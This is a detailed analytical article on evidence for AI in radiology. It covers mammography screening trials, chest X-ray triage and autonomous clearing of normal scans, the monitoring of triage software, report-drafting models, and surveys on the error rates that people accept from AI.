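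| All cancers within two years (calculated) | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether interval cancers would become more common when most women had only one human reader. They had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the non-inferiority test.

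The same interval also includes 1, so the trial did not prove a fall in interval cancers (P = 0.41). The true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. Several accounts still present the 12% difference as a finding, including Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, whose headline is "Fewer missed cancer cases". A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% fall.

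Similar caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48), and fewer of the types that tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59). These counts overlap, since one tumour can be invasive, large and aggressive. Even a difference as large as the biggest one would arise by chance about one time in nine if the groups were really alike.

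The evidence for a rise in detection is much stronger. Sánchez reports a detection ratio of 1.29, with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.51. The German study cited earlier, which did not randomise women, also found a rise.

Sensitivity also rose significantly (P = 0.031), but this is easy to misread because each extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not it would ever have caused symptoms. Two randomised groups of equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet sensitivity was calculated from 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. If AI had found the same extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%, accounting for more than two-thirds of the observed gain.

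### Where the extra cancers came from

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years. Per 1,000 women, that is 1.4 more cancers found at screening and 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the fall in interval cancers would be about 0.6 per 1,000, less than half the number of extra detections. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared between screens.

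This fits the limit on added detection derived earlier. With double reading, there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. If 20–25% of them were visible on the screening mammogram, perfect reading would have prevented 0.35 to 0.44 per 1,000. The observed fall of 0.2 per 1,000 is about half of that, though because of chance variation the true share could be anywhere from none to all.

Better software may not help radiologists find many more cancers. *Performance across different versions* compares the version that MASAI used with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version improved only on cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, giving the highest score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

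The remaining extra cancers in MASAI, about 1.2 per 1,000 women, must be ones that screening would otherwise have found at a later round or ones that would never have caused trouble. Earlier detection could explain all of them. Earlier reviews found that up to half of the cancers detected at one round already show some sign on the previous mammogram. If the next round finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, up to 2.5 per 1,000 could therefore have been found early. That is an upper limit, since many such signs are too vague to act on, but it is about twice the 1.2 per 1,000 that needs explaining.

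Overdiagnosis could also explain some of the extra cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of them were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. This is weak evidence, because cancers that would never have grown are also small and have not spread. In comments published by the Science Media Centre on the trial's interim results, one expert suggested comparing the grades and biological types of the cancers in the two groups. If they were similar, overdiagnosis would be less of a worry.

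Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had not left the milk ducts, which carry a greater risk of overdiagnosis. However, sensitivity can't show whether AI found more of these early cancers. They rarely cause symptoms, so few appear as interval cancers (7 in the AI group and 4 in the other), and sensitivity for them is close to 100% however many a programme finds.

Sánchez points out that the MASAI analyses did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer among their endpoints. If there was no overdiagnosis, the AI group should have about 65 fewer cancers than the comparison group in the next screening round. This test works only if the comparison group continues without AI, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using it. Once both groups have AI, screening will find any overdiagnosed cancers in the comparison group too,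 and the difference that would reveal overdiagnosis will disappear.

MASAI is also one trial in one country. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that it tested a single AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Less experienced readers might gain more from the AI's marks, but they might also miss more when reading without a second radiologist, as happened for most women in the trial.

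### GEMINI: a second look after double reading

MASAI changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from sending the most suspicious mammograms to two readers. GEMINI, a 2023 study of screening in the Grampian region of Scotland, tested one use of AI on its own. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual without seeing the software's result, so it could not make them careless. After they had decided, reviewers checked the cases of women whom the software had flagged but the radiologists had not recalled.

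*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on 10,889 women. Ordinary reading found 106 cancers. The software flagged another 1,345 women (12.4%), and the reviewers recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. That is 10.4% more cancers, with 44 false alarms, or four for each additional cancer. With so few cases, the true gain could be between about 5% and 19%.

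Reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the flags, so the work was lighter than the number of flags suggests. They dismissed 1,290 flags, most often because the area looked the same as on an earlier mammogram (54%) or had harmless features (30%). Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to arbitration in ordinary reading, where the arbitrators had decided against recall, so seeing the software's mark seems to have changed some decisions.

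The researchers also simulated 17 ways of combining the software with human readers. In their preferred version, the software replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both classified a mammogram as normal, and the extra review remained in place. This would have kept the 10.4% gain without raising the recall rate. It would also have cut human readings by 31% if one person settled each disagreement, or by 19% if three did. But the simulation assumes that first readers would behave the same way without a human second reader, and Kunar's experiments are a reason to doubt that.

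GEMINI has not yet counted interval cancers, so it can't show how many of the 1,290 women whose flags the reviewers dismissed had cancer, or whether the 11 extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. The study also left out women whose mammograms the software could not process, about one in ten of those sent to it, and nearly 5,000 others because of a computer error.

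### Google's system in English breast screening

Two linked studies of Google's AI system have the follow-up that GEMINI lacks, because they used old mammograms from women whose later history the researchers knew. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tests the system on its own. The system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and flagged 25% of the interval cancers. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%), or about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

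The second study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when people have to act on those flags. It used mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. One arm used the original decisions of two human readers, and the other replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Twenty-two mammogram readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's normal rules. The women's records covered 39 months, so they included interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening.

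| Share of cancers recalled | Two humans, before arbitration | Human and AI, before arbitration | Two humans, after arbitration | Human and AI, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening (352) | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the team with AI flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers as the two humans did. Arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage. Final sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. AI with arbitration was non-inferior to two human readers, but it did not find cancers earlier.

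The arbitrators overruled the AI system on 93 women who had cancer. Ordinary screening had found the cancer in 13 of them, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next round. The researchers could check the location for 84 of the 93 women. The system had marked at least one cancer correctly in 48 of them. In the other 36 it had marked only the wrong place, so the flag was right only by accident. An arbitrator who looked at the wrong spot and saw nothing suspicious had good grounds to dismiss the flag, so not all 93 cases should be counted as automation neglect.

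The arbitrators also overruled the AI system on 2,307 women without cancer, avoiding about 25 false alarms for each flagged cancer they dismissed. Someone who accepts at most nine false alarms per detection would approve of that trade, but the women cited earlier, who would accept 500, would not. The case for recalling everyone the system flagged is probably weaker than this ratio suggests, because a recall aimed at the wrong spot may not find the cancer.

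Earlier mammograms seem to have influenced these decisions. They were available for 75% of the 93 dismissed cancers, but for only about half of all the cases in the AI arm that went to arbitration. The readers knew that the AI system did not use earlier images. As in GEMINI, they may have treated an unchanged area as harmless, which is usually right but is wrong when the area is a slow-growing cancer.

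Replacing the second reader with AI also moved work from reading to arbitration. Arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Applying that assumption to the published counts gives a saving of only about a third at both centres. Arbitration may also require the most experienced staff, so a centre with few of them could face a new shortage.

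The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 cases at 12 live screening sites in London, without letting it affect care. Google's Lihong Xi and Daniel Golden report, in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (2026), that modern images differed from the historical ones used to set the system up. The system flagged more women than intended. The researchers raised the threshold after two weeks, but the system still recalled more women than the human readers did, according to Dara O'Hare of Imperial College London. The software in GEMINI also flagged more women than on older images from the same region, 14.6% compared with 13.0%. A hospital that sets a threshold on old scans should therefore expect more flags, and more arbitration, than its tests predicted. The EDITH trial, which compares several AI systems in British screening, will face the same problem.

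### LungIMPACT: faster reports and the same wait

AI can also help by moving suspicious scans to the front of the queue, even if it finds nothing new. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts, tested this on chest X-rays requested by general practitioners. Researchers switched AI prioritisation on or off at random each day, but AI analysed the X-rays either way. According to *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, the analysis covered 93,326 X-rays, and doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people (0.6%).

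The median time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 days without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. Cancer stage at diagnosis was also similar.

UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that prioritisation did cut the median time to a radiologist's report, from 47 to 34 hours. But even if all 13 hours had carried through to the diagnosis, they would have shortened a 46-day wait by only about half a day, which patients would hardly have noticed. Most of the wait came after the report, when the patient needed a CT appointment, a clinic visit and a meeting of specialists. The national target is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and only 477 patients in the trial had one that quickly.

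Patients waited longer for a diagnosis when the radiologist had not reported their X-ray as abnormal. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when the radiologist and the software both classified the X-ray as abnormal, and 177 days when both classified it as normal. For another 53 patients, nearly a tenth of those with cancer, the software flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report mentioned no abnormality. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days.

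Acting on those 53 flags might have saved some patients two months, far more than any change to the queue could. But the software and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, or about 28,000, which is more than 500 disagreements for each of the 53 cancers. In some of those disagreements, the radiologist saw something the software didn't flag. Some of the 53 flags may also have pointed to a harmless shadow elsewhere in the lung. Because AI was available in both groups, the trial can't show whether radiologists found more cancers with it than they would have found alone.

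## How does AI perform when it clears scans alone?

In autonomous triage, the software takes some scans off radiologists' reading list, whereas in LungIMPACT it only changed the order in which they read the X-rays. The software gives each scan a suspicion score and reports every scan below a threshold as normal, and radiologists read the rest. The hospital sets the threshold so low that almost no abnormal scan scores below it.

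When AI clears scans alone, sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that still reach a radiologist. Specificity is the share of normal scans that the software clears, so it determines how much work the hospital saves.

Clearing scans doesn't find anything that radiologists now miss. The patient benefits only if the software passes the scan on and the radiologist then reports the abnormality, so

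Sensitivity with triage = radiologists' sensitivity − share of abnormal scans that the software clears and a radiologist would have reported

Triage can at best leave sensitivity unchanged, unless the software also points out suspicious areas or radiologists use the time they save to read the remaining scans more accurately.

### Choosing a threshold for chest X-rays

Louis Plesner, a radiologist in Copenhagen, and his colleagues measured this trade-off in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). They collected the X-rays of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals and adapted a commercial product to give each X-ray a single score. Without seeing the scores, two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of the X-rays remarkable and 730 unremarkable.

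| Software's sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared (calculated) | Share of all X-rays cleared (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 25 | 21% |

Lowering the AI's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% lets it clear 15 more unremarkable X-rays for each extra miss. Lowering it again to 98.0% clears only about 3 more per extra miss. The 99.9% figure is based on a single miss, so the true miss rate at that threshold could be as high as about 0.5%. The researchers also set the thresholds using the same X-rays they tested on, and Plesner wants a trial in live practice before hospitals adopt any of them.

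The hospitals' own radiology reports had a sensitivity of 87.2% and missed 158 of the remarkable X-rays. When the researchers set the software to miss 158 as well, its misses were more serious. Twenty-seven were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists' (P = 0.01), and 80 didn't matter clinically, compared with 100 of the radiologists'. To match the radiologists on critical misses, the software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4%, so it could miss only about a third as many X-rays in total.

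Plesner's explanation, in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, is that radiologists consider the patient's situation when they interpret an image and the software doesn't. Radiologists may also have seen some harmless findings and left them out of the report, which would count as misses here. Either way, software that only matches radiologists' overall sensitivity would probably miss dangerous findings more often than they do.

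### ChestLink

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first imaging software with a European certificate for reporting chest X-rays without a radiologist. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested it on 1,529 patients from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28.0%) and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one of the 617 with a critical finding. Its sensitivity was therefore 99.1% for any abnormality and 99.8% for critical ones, compared with 72.3% and 93.5% for the radiologists' reports.

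The sensitivities of ChestLink and of radiology reports measure different things, although the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging compared them in its headline, *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. An abnormal X-ray counts as detected by ChestLink if the software sends it to a radiologist, who may still overlook the problem. Software that sent every X-ray to a radiologist would have a sensitivity of 100% and be useless. If radiologists would have reported 72% of the 10 abnormal X-rays that ChestLink cleared, using it would have lowered the hospitals' sensitivity by about 0.7 percentage points.

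The AI would also have taken only 8.5% of all the X-rays off the radiologists' list, because most of these patients had something wrong with them. *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a British evaluation of 82,761 chest X-ray reports in which ChestLink cleared 26.5% of the normal X-rays, or 12% of the total. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit highlights study on ChestLink application* reports a specificity of 36.4% and a sensitivity of 99.8% for 10,000 X-rays from Finnish primary care. If nine in ten primary-care X-rays were normal, ChestLink would clear about a third of all the X-rays at that specificity.

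### A year of X-rays at five British sites

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test. For a year, commercial software called Annalise CXR Enterprise scored 63,083 chest X-rays at five National Health Service hospital sites in a silent trial, meaning the results did not affect anyone's care. It classified 12,422 of them (20%) as normal. Measured against the radiologists' reports, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%.

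The software and the report both called an X-ray normal in 18.5% of all cases, or about 11,670. The software cleared roughly 750 more X-rays although the report seemed to describe an abnormality. The researchers threw out 412 of these disagreements because the language program that sorted the reports into normal and abnormal had misread the text. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and judged 31 to be clinically significant misses by the software.

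Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. But the software can only make this kind of mistake on an X-ray it clears. It cleared 12,422, so the miss rate among those is 0.25%, or 1 in 400, which is the relevant figure for a patient whose X-ray the software clears. The 0.05% figure can look better simply because a hospital takes more abnormal X-rays, which the software doesn't clear.

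The experts did not look at the 11,670 X-rays that both the software and the radiologist called normal, so the 31 excludes any abnormality that both missed. If radiologists overlook half of the significant findings that the software overlooks, the software missed about 62, or 0.5% of the X-rays it cleared. Removing the radiologist would not add the other 31 misses, because those patients would have received a normal report anyway. So 31 is a reasonable estimate of the misses this would add at a hospital, but it undercounts the software's total misses.

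### Breast screening

Far more scans are normal in breast screening, so triage could save more work. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (PRAIM) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, made by Vara, tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists who were about to clear a mammogram that it had rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

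The radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the viewer that showed the AI results. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a gain of 8%. After the researchers corrected for who read each mammogram and how the software had tagged it, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, which is the 17.6% gain mentioned earlier. They tested the correction on simulated data and with a placebo analysis and found no sign of remaining bias, but more than half of the reported gain depends on the correction.

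The software tagged 262,055 mammograms (56.7% of the total) as normal. Radiologists found 45 cancers among them, or about 1 per 5,800 mammograms. These 45 were 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study.

The researchers then calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms in the AI group, the programme would have missed 20 cancers and recalled about 1,885 fewer healthy women. Two radiologists read each tagged mammogram, so finding those 20 cancers took roughly 310,000 readings, or 15,500 per cancer. A second reader in the Dutch programme described earlier found about one extra cancer per 1,200 mammograms.

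Detection in this scenario was still 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, but the gain came from the safety net, not from clearing scans. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert, ten times as many as the programme would have lost. A product that only cleared mammograms would have lost cancers without finding any extra ones. The scenario also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms in the same way, and PRAIM's results do not yet include interval cancers.

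Radiologists found the 45 cancers at a lower rate in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000 tagged mammograms) than in the comparison group (2.3 per 10,000). The tag may have made them less careful, which would fit Kunar's experiments with unmarked cancers. However, they recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), and with only 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, the difference in detection could be chance. The groups are also hard to compare because radiologists regularly switched software.

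AI misses more cancers when it clears more scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which only those with high AI scores would go to a radiologist. This would cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

### Vara's certificate and its monitoring system

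Vara's certificate of September 2026 allows this kind of triage in organised screening but not for women with symptoms. European medical device rules put the software in class IIb, which covers medium- to high-risk devices. National guidelines determine whether a programme may use it. The Next Web reports that Vara expects nobody to switch immediately.

Vara credits the certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). According to the company's announcement, reproduced in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), ATMON sets the threshold at each site and tracks changes in the X-ray machines, system health and daily performance. If these measures move outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every scan. The Next Web reports that ATMON also tracks cancer detection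 and recall rates.

Tracking the share of mammograms that the software tags as normal each month should catch some failures quickly. A typical PRAIM site screened about 24,000 women a year, or 2,000 a month. If the software usually tags 57% of mammograms as normal, chance alone would rarely move a month's figure by more than about 2 percentage points. A new X-ray machine that made images look cleaner and raised the figure to 61% would stand out within a month.

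A rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. The same site would clear about 13,800 mammograms a year. At the rate in PRAIM, these would include an average of 2.4 cancers that radiologists would have found. If the site treated six or more in a year as a warning sign, it would get a false alarm in about 4% of normal years. If the average doubled to 4.8, the site would have only about a 35% chance of noticing in the first year, and it would need nearly four years of data for an 80% chance.

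Even that assumes someone counts the misses, but nobody reads these mammograms after triage. A missed cancer would come to light when the woman found a lump or at her next screening, up to two years later. If she found a lump, hers would be one of many interval cancers. At the rate in MASAI's comparison group, 24,000 screened women would have about 42 interval cancers over two years, and that number could easily vary by a dozen by chance.

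Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared scans. They consider incident reports insufficient because staff report few problems with medical devices. Sampling works better for chest X-rays than for mammograms. Each of the five sites in Storey and colleagues' trial would have cleared about 2,500 X-rays in the year, with about six significant misses. If a site re-read 1,200 of them, about half, and found no significant miss, it could conclude by the rule of three that the rate was below about 0.25%. To show in the same way that a breast screening site misses fewer than 2 cancers per 10,000 cleared mammograms, radiologists would have to re-read 15,000, more than the site clears in a year.

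Pooling results across sites would make it easier to detect a rise in the number of cancers the software misses. Vara's documents give figures between 150,000 and 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. At the PRAIM rate, roughly 15 to 24 cancers a month would be among the mammograms tagged normal. While radiologists at most sites still read those mammograms, Vara could detect a doubling of that number within a month or two. It could find a fault in a new version of the software this way, but not a problem with one machine at one site, and it would lose the information as more sites stopped reading the tagged mammograms. A site could also add mammograms with known cancers to its regular workload, as Evans and colleagues did in Boston, and count how many the software cleared.

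### The scans that remain

When AI clears some scans alone, abnormal scans make up a larger share of those left for radiologists. In PRAIM, the screening programme found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 mammograms. Without the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, the rate would have been 14.2 per 1,000. In the Danish chest X-ray study, removing the X-rays that the AI cleared at the 99.0% threshold would have raised the share of remarkable X-rays from 63% to 76%.

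Radiologists might then find slightly more, because people miss targets less often when targets are more common. They would probably also recall more healthy people for the same reason. The effect is likely to be modest, because an increase from 6.2 to 14.2 is only about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

Nash and colleagues worry more about how hard the remaining work would be for radiologists. A list without easy scans may be more tiring, and radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may lose their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees also need normal scans to learn from. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks and leaving some normal X-rays on the list.

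Removing the 57% of mammograms tagged normal would save only about 43% of the reading time, because radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on those mammograms and 67 seconds on the others.

### Findings the software was never trained on

Software can clear a scan only of the abnormalities it looks for. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* used a product called Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, which scores X-rays for ten abnormalities, including lung nodules, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart, but not broken ribs or misplaced tubes. The product wasn't designed to identify normal X-rays, so the researchers subtracted the highest of the ten scores from 100 and called the result "normality".

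If a finding has no effect on the software's scores, the software will clear scans with that finding as often as it clears normal scans. With the Danish 99.0% threshold, that would be 47% of the time, so the software would have a sensitivity of 53% for this finding and 99% overall. If 1 in 200 abnormal scans showed such a finding, it would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate, and a hospital that checked only the overall figure wouldn't notice. Even if the threshold were lowered to reach 99.9% overall sensitivity, the software would still clear a quarter of these scans.

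This is the worst case, because a patient with a rare disease often also has a common abnormality, such as fluid in the lung, which would send the scan to a radiologist. Software can also look for more findings, and the Danish researchers' product combined scores for 85. Even so, it missed a faint rib fracture at every threshold, as did the radiologist who wrote the report. *Med-AR* (2026), a paper on training chest X-ray models, notes that a few common findings supply most of the training examples, so a model can score well overall and still fail on rare conditions.

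Some problems can't be settled from the image. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. They want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition of "normal" before hospitals use such software, and want manufacturers to publish the definition they used. In Britain, the law currently requires a human to sign each report.

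A hospital that wants to know whether the software misses a particular rare abnormality has to test for that abnormality separately, and few hospitals have the 300 or so examples needed to show a miss rate below 1%.

### Systems that draft whole reports

Newer systems write a full report and aren't tied to a fixed list of findings. The Israeli company Aidoc released results for one of them, First Read, on 30 November 2026. Specialists reviewed more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which reports had used it, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). They found clinically important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it, compared with 3.3% and 4.8% for chest X-rays. These rates combine all findings, so a system could achieve them by catching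 common ones that radiologists overlook and still be poor at rare ones. A radiologist also checked every draft, so the study doesn't show how First Read would do alone.

*RadMatch* (2026) compares AI-drafted reports with radiologists' reports finding by finding, and counts misses separately from claims that the radiologist's report doesn't support. On CT scans, the drafting models did worse than a fixed template that describes every scan as normal. The template misses every abnormality but never raises a false alarm, so the models must have made many errors to do worse.

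Specialised training reduces how often a model reports abnormalities that aren't there. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Neuro-VL on nearly a million brain scans from the University of Michigan's hospitals. They compared it with GPT-5.4, a general model that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. In one experiment, they tested both models on 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal. When the request was neutral, Neuro-VL avoided claiming a significant abnormality on 96.1% of the scans and GPT-5.4 on 87.7%. When the request wrongly assumed that there was an abnormality and gave its location, the figures were 97.3% for Neuro-VL and 51.4% for GPT-5.4.

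The reverse problem matters more for rare diseases. A doctor who orders a scan usually suspects something common, and a model that accepts the suggestion will overlook a less likely diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 246 MRI scans of patients with a brain tumour (glioma) or a stroke. GPT-5.4 gave a compatible answer 99.6% of the time when the request contained the correct diagnosis and 44.5% of the time when it contained the wrong one. Neuro-VL's rate fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. Neither disease is rare among brain scans, so the experiment measures how easily the models are misled rather than how well they recognise unusual conditions.

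Most tests of these systems are too small to measure performance on rare findings well. *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, from the software company Harrison.ai, cites a study that tested four report-drafting systems on 212 chest X-rays, where a finding present on 1 in 100 would appear about twice. Radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of the reports from Harrison.ai's system and 16% to 57% of those from the other three.

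### General AI models on unusual diagnoses

CRASH Lab, an Indian research group, tests general AI models and radiologists on naming the diagnosis in difficult cases. In the first version of its test, in September 2025, radiologists were right on 83% of cases and the best model on 30%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 51%, ahead of trainee radiologists at 45%, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

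The 2026 version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed nearly as many cases correctly as the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The main score also depends on confidence. A fully confident answer earns the most points if it is correct and loses as many if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a human.

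Like the first version, RadLE 2.0 uses cases chosen for difficulty, so it doesn't measure routine misses. Its confidence ratings are still relevant to triage, because models that write text have no threshold to adjust, which Ranjit and colleagues list as a general weakness. A hospital could instead let the model report only the scans for which it states high confidence. That would work only if those reports were rarely wrong, and several of the leading models in RadLE 2.0 gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence.

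## Must an automated reader beat radiologists before it is deployed?

Most people surveyed about medical AI want it to make fewer mistakes than the humans who do the job now. In 2025 Rasmus Arvidsson and his colleagues sent a questionnaire to 500 Swedish physicians and 500 other adults, all chosen at random. It described three tasks, none of them reading scans, and gave the human success rate for each. In one, a nurse decides which people with chest pain need urgent care, and correctly refers 84 of every 100 who do. Physicians wanted AI to refer at least 95 of them, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 people who don't need urgent care, and both groups wanted AI to refer only 50.

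Changing the threshold could not meet both demands. On the bell curves used earlier, the nurse's d′ is about 0.6, and the physicians were asking for about 1.6. The public's demand is impossible to verify, because software that caught 300 emergencies in a row could still be missing 1% of emergencies. University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* reports that respondents had only moderate trust in medical AI, so some may have set a high bar in case the software turned out worse than advertised. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public surveyed replied. The question also assumed a nurse was available, so the answers don't show what people would accept if there were no nurse.

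Radiology staff in Copenhagen were also stricter with AI. When a hospital there began using software that grades arthritis on knee X-rays, it misjudged the first patient. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, then asked staff, including secretaries, what error rate they would accept on such X-rays. The average answer from 44 people was 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. This excludes one person who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI, and including that answer would raise the AI average to 8.4%. In earlier tests, human readers had been wrong on 10–14% of knee X-rays and this software on 13%. The staff would therefore have accepted many of the human readers but rejected the software, which was about as accurate.

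Chu, Ahmed and colleagues surveyed 161 radiologists for *Radiologists’ Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* (2023). Of those who answered the question, 76% wanted software to find at least 90% of pancreatic cancers on CT, although published detection rates for radiologists range from 74% to 96%. Most also wanted a specificity of 95% and fewer than five false alarms per cancer. These demands conflict when the disease is rare. Software that finds 90% of cancers with a specificity of 95% stays under five false alarms per cancer only if at least 1 scan in about 90 shows a cancer. If 1 scan in 1,000 did, the software would raise about 55 false alarms per cancer.

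Only 19% of the radiologists surveyed by Chu and colleagues thought that software would be useful if it found 80% of the cancers. But a radiologist who misses 20% of cancers could gain a lot from such software, provided the two don't miss the same ones. Chu and colleagues also think that a tool that performs below their respondents' minimum could improve radiologists' reports.

Some patients object to AI reading alone for reasons other than accuracy. In the RSNA 2025 Daily Bulletin, Melissa Silverberg describes a survey of 1,041 patients at an Irish radiology department. Two-thirds were comfortable with a radiologist and AI reading their images together, but only 20.4% would accept AI as the sole reader, even if it were quicker or more accurate.

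### The case for demanding better software

The Swedish respondents have a good argument, because the same number of misses can do different amounts of harm. When the software in Plesner and colleagues' study missed as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists did, its misses were more often critical, perhaps because it couldn't consider the patient's situation. Software that overlooks a certain kind of fracture also does so at every hospital that uses it, whereas if one radiologist tends to overlook it, colleagues will catch it in other patients.

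But these are reasons to measure dangerous misses separately, and they don't show that software has to be better overall. A hospital could require the software to match radiologists on critical findings and accept a few more misses of harmless ones. To meet even that standard, though, the software in that study would have had to miss fewer X-rays overall.

Requiring proof that software beats radiologists would also keep out good software when a finding is rare. Showing that 90% sensitivity is better than 85% takes 470 abnormal scans. If the finding appears on 1 scan in 10,000, that means collecting 4.7 million scans, and no radiologist has ever had to pass such a test.

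### The case for matching radiologists and saving their time

Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI need not have lower error rates than humans if it meets reasonable standards and helps short-staffed departments. That help is urgent because demand for imaging is growing much faster than the supply of people to read it, according to the American College of Radiology's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics*. The College doesn't expect the current way of working to keep up.

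In the German PRAIM study, leaving the tagged mammograms unread would have saved about 310,000 readings and missed 20 cancers. If radiologists used those readings on mammograms that only one person now reads, and found cancers at the same rate as the Dutch second readers, they would find about 260 more.

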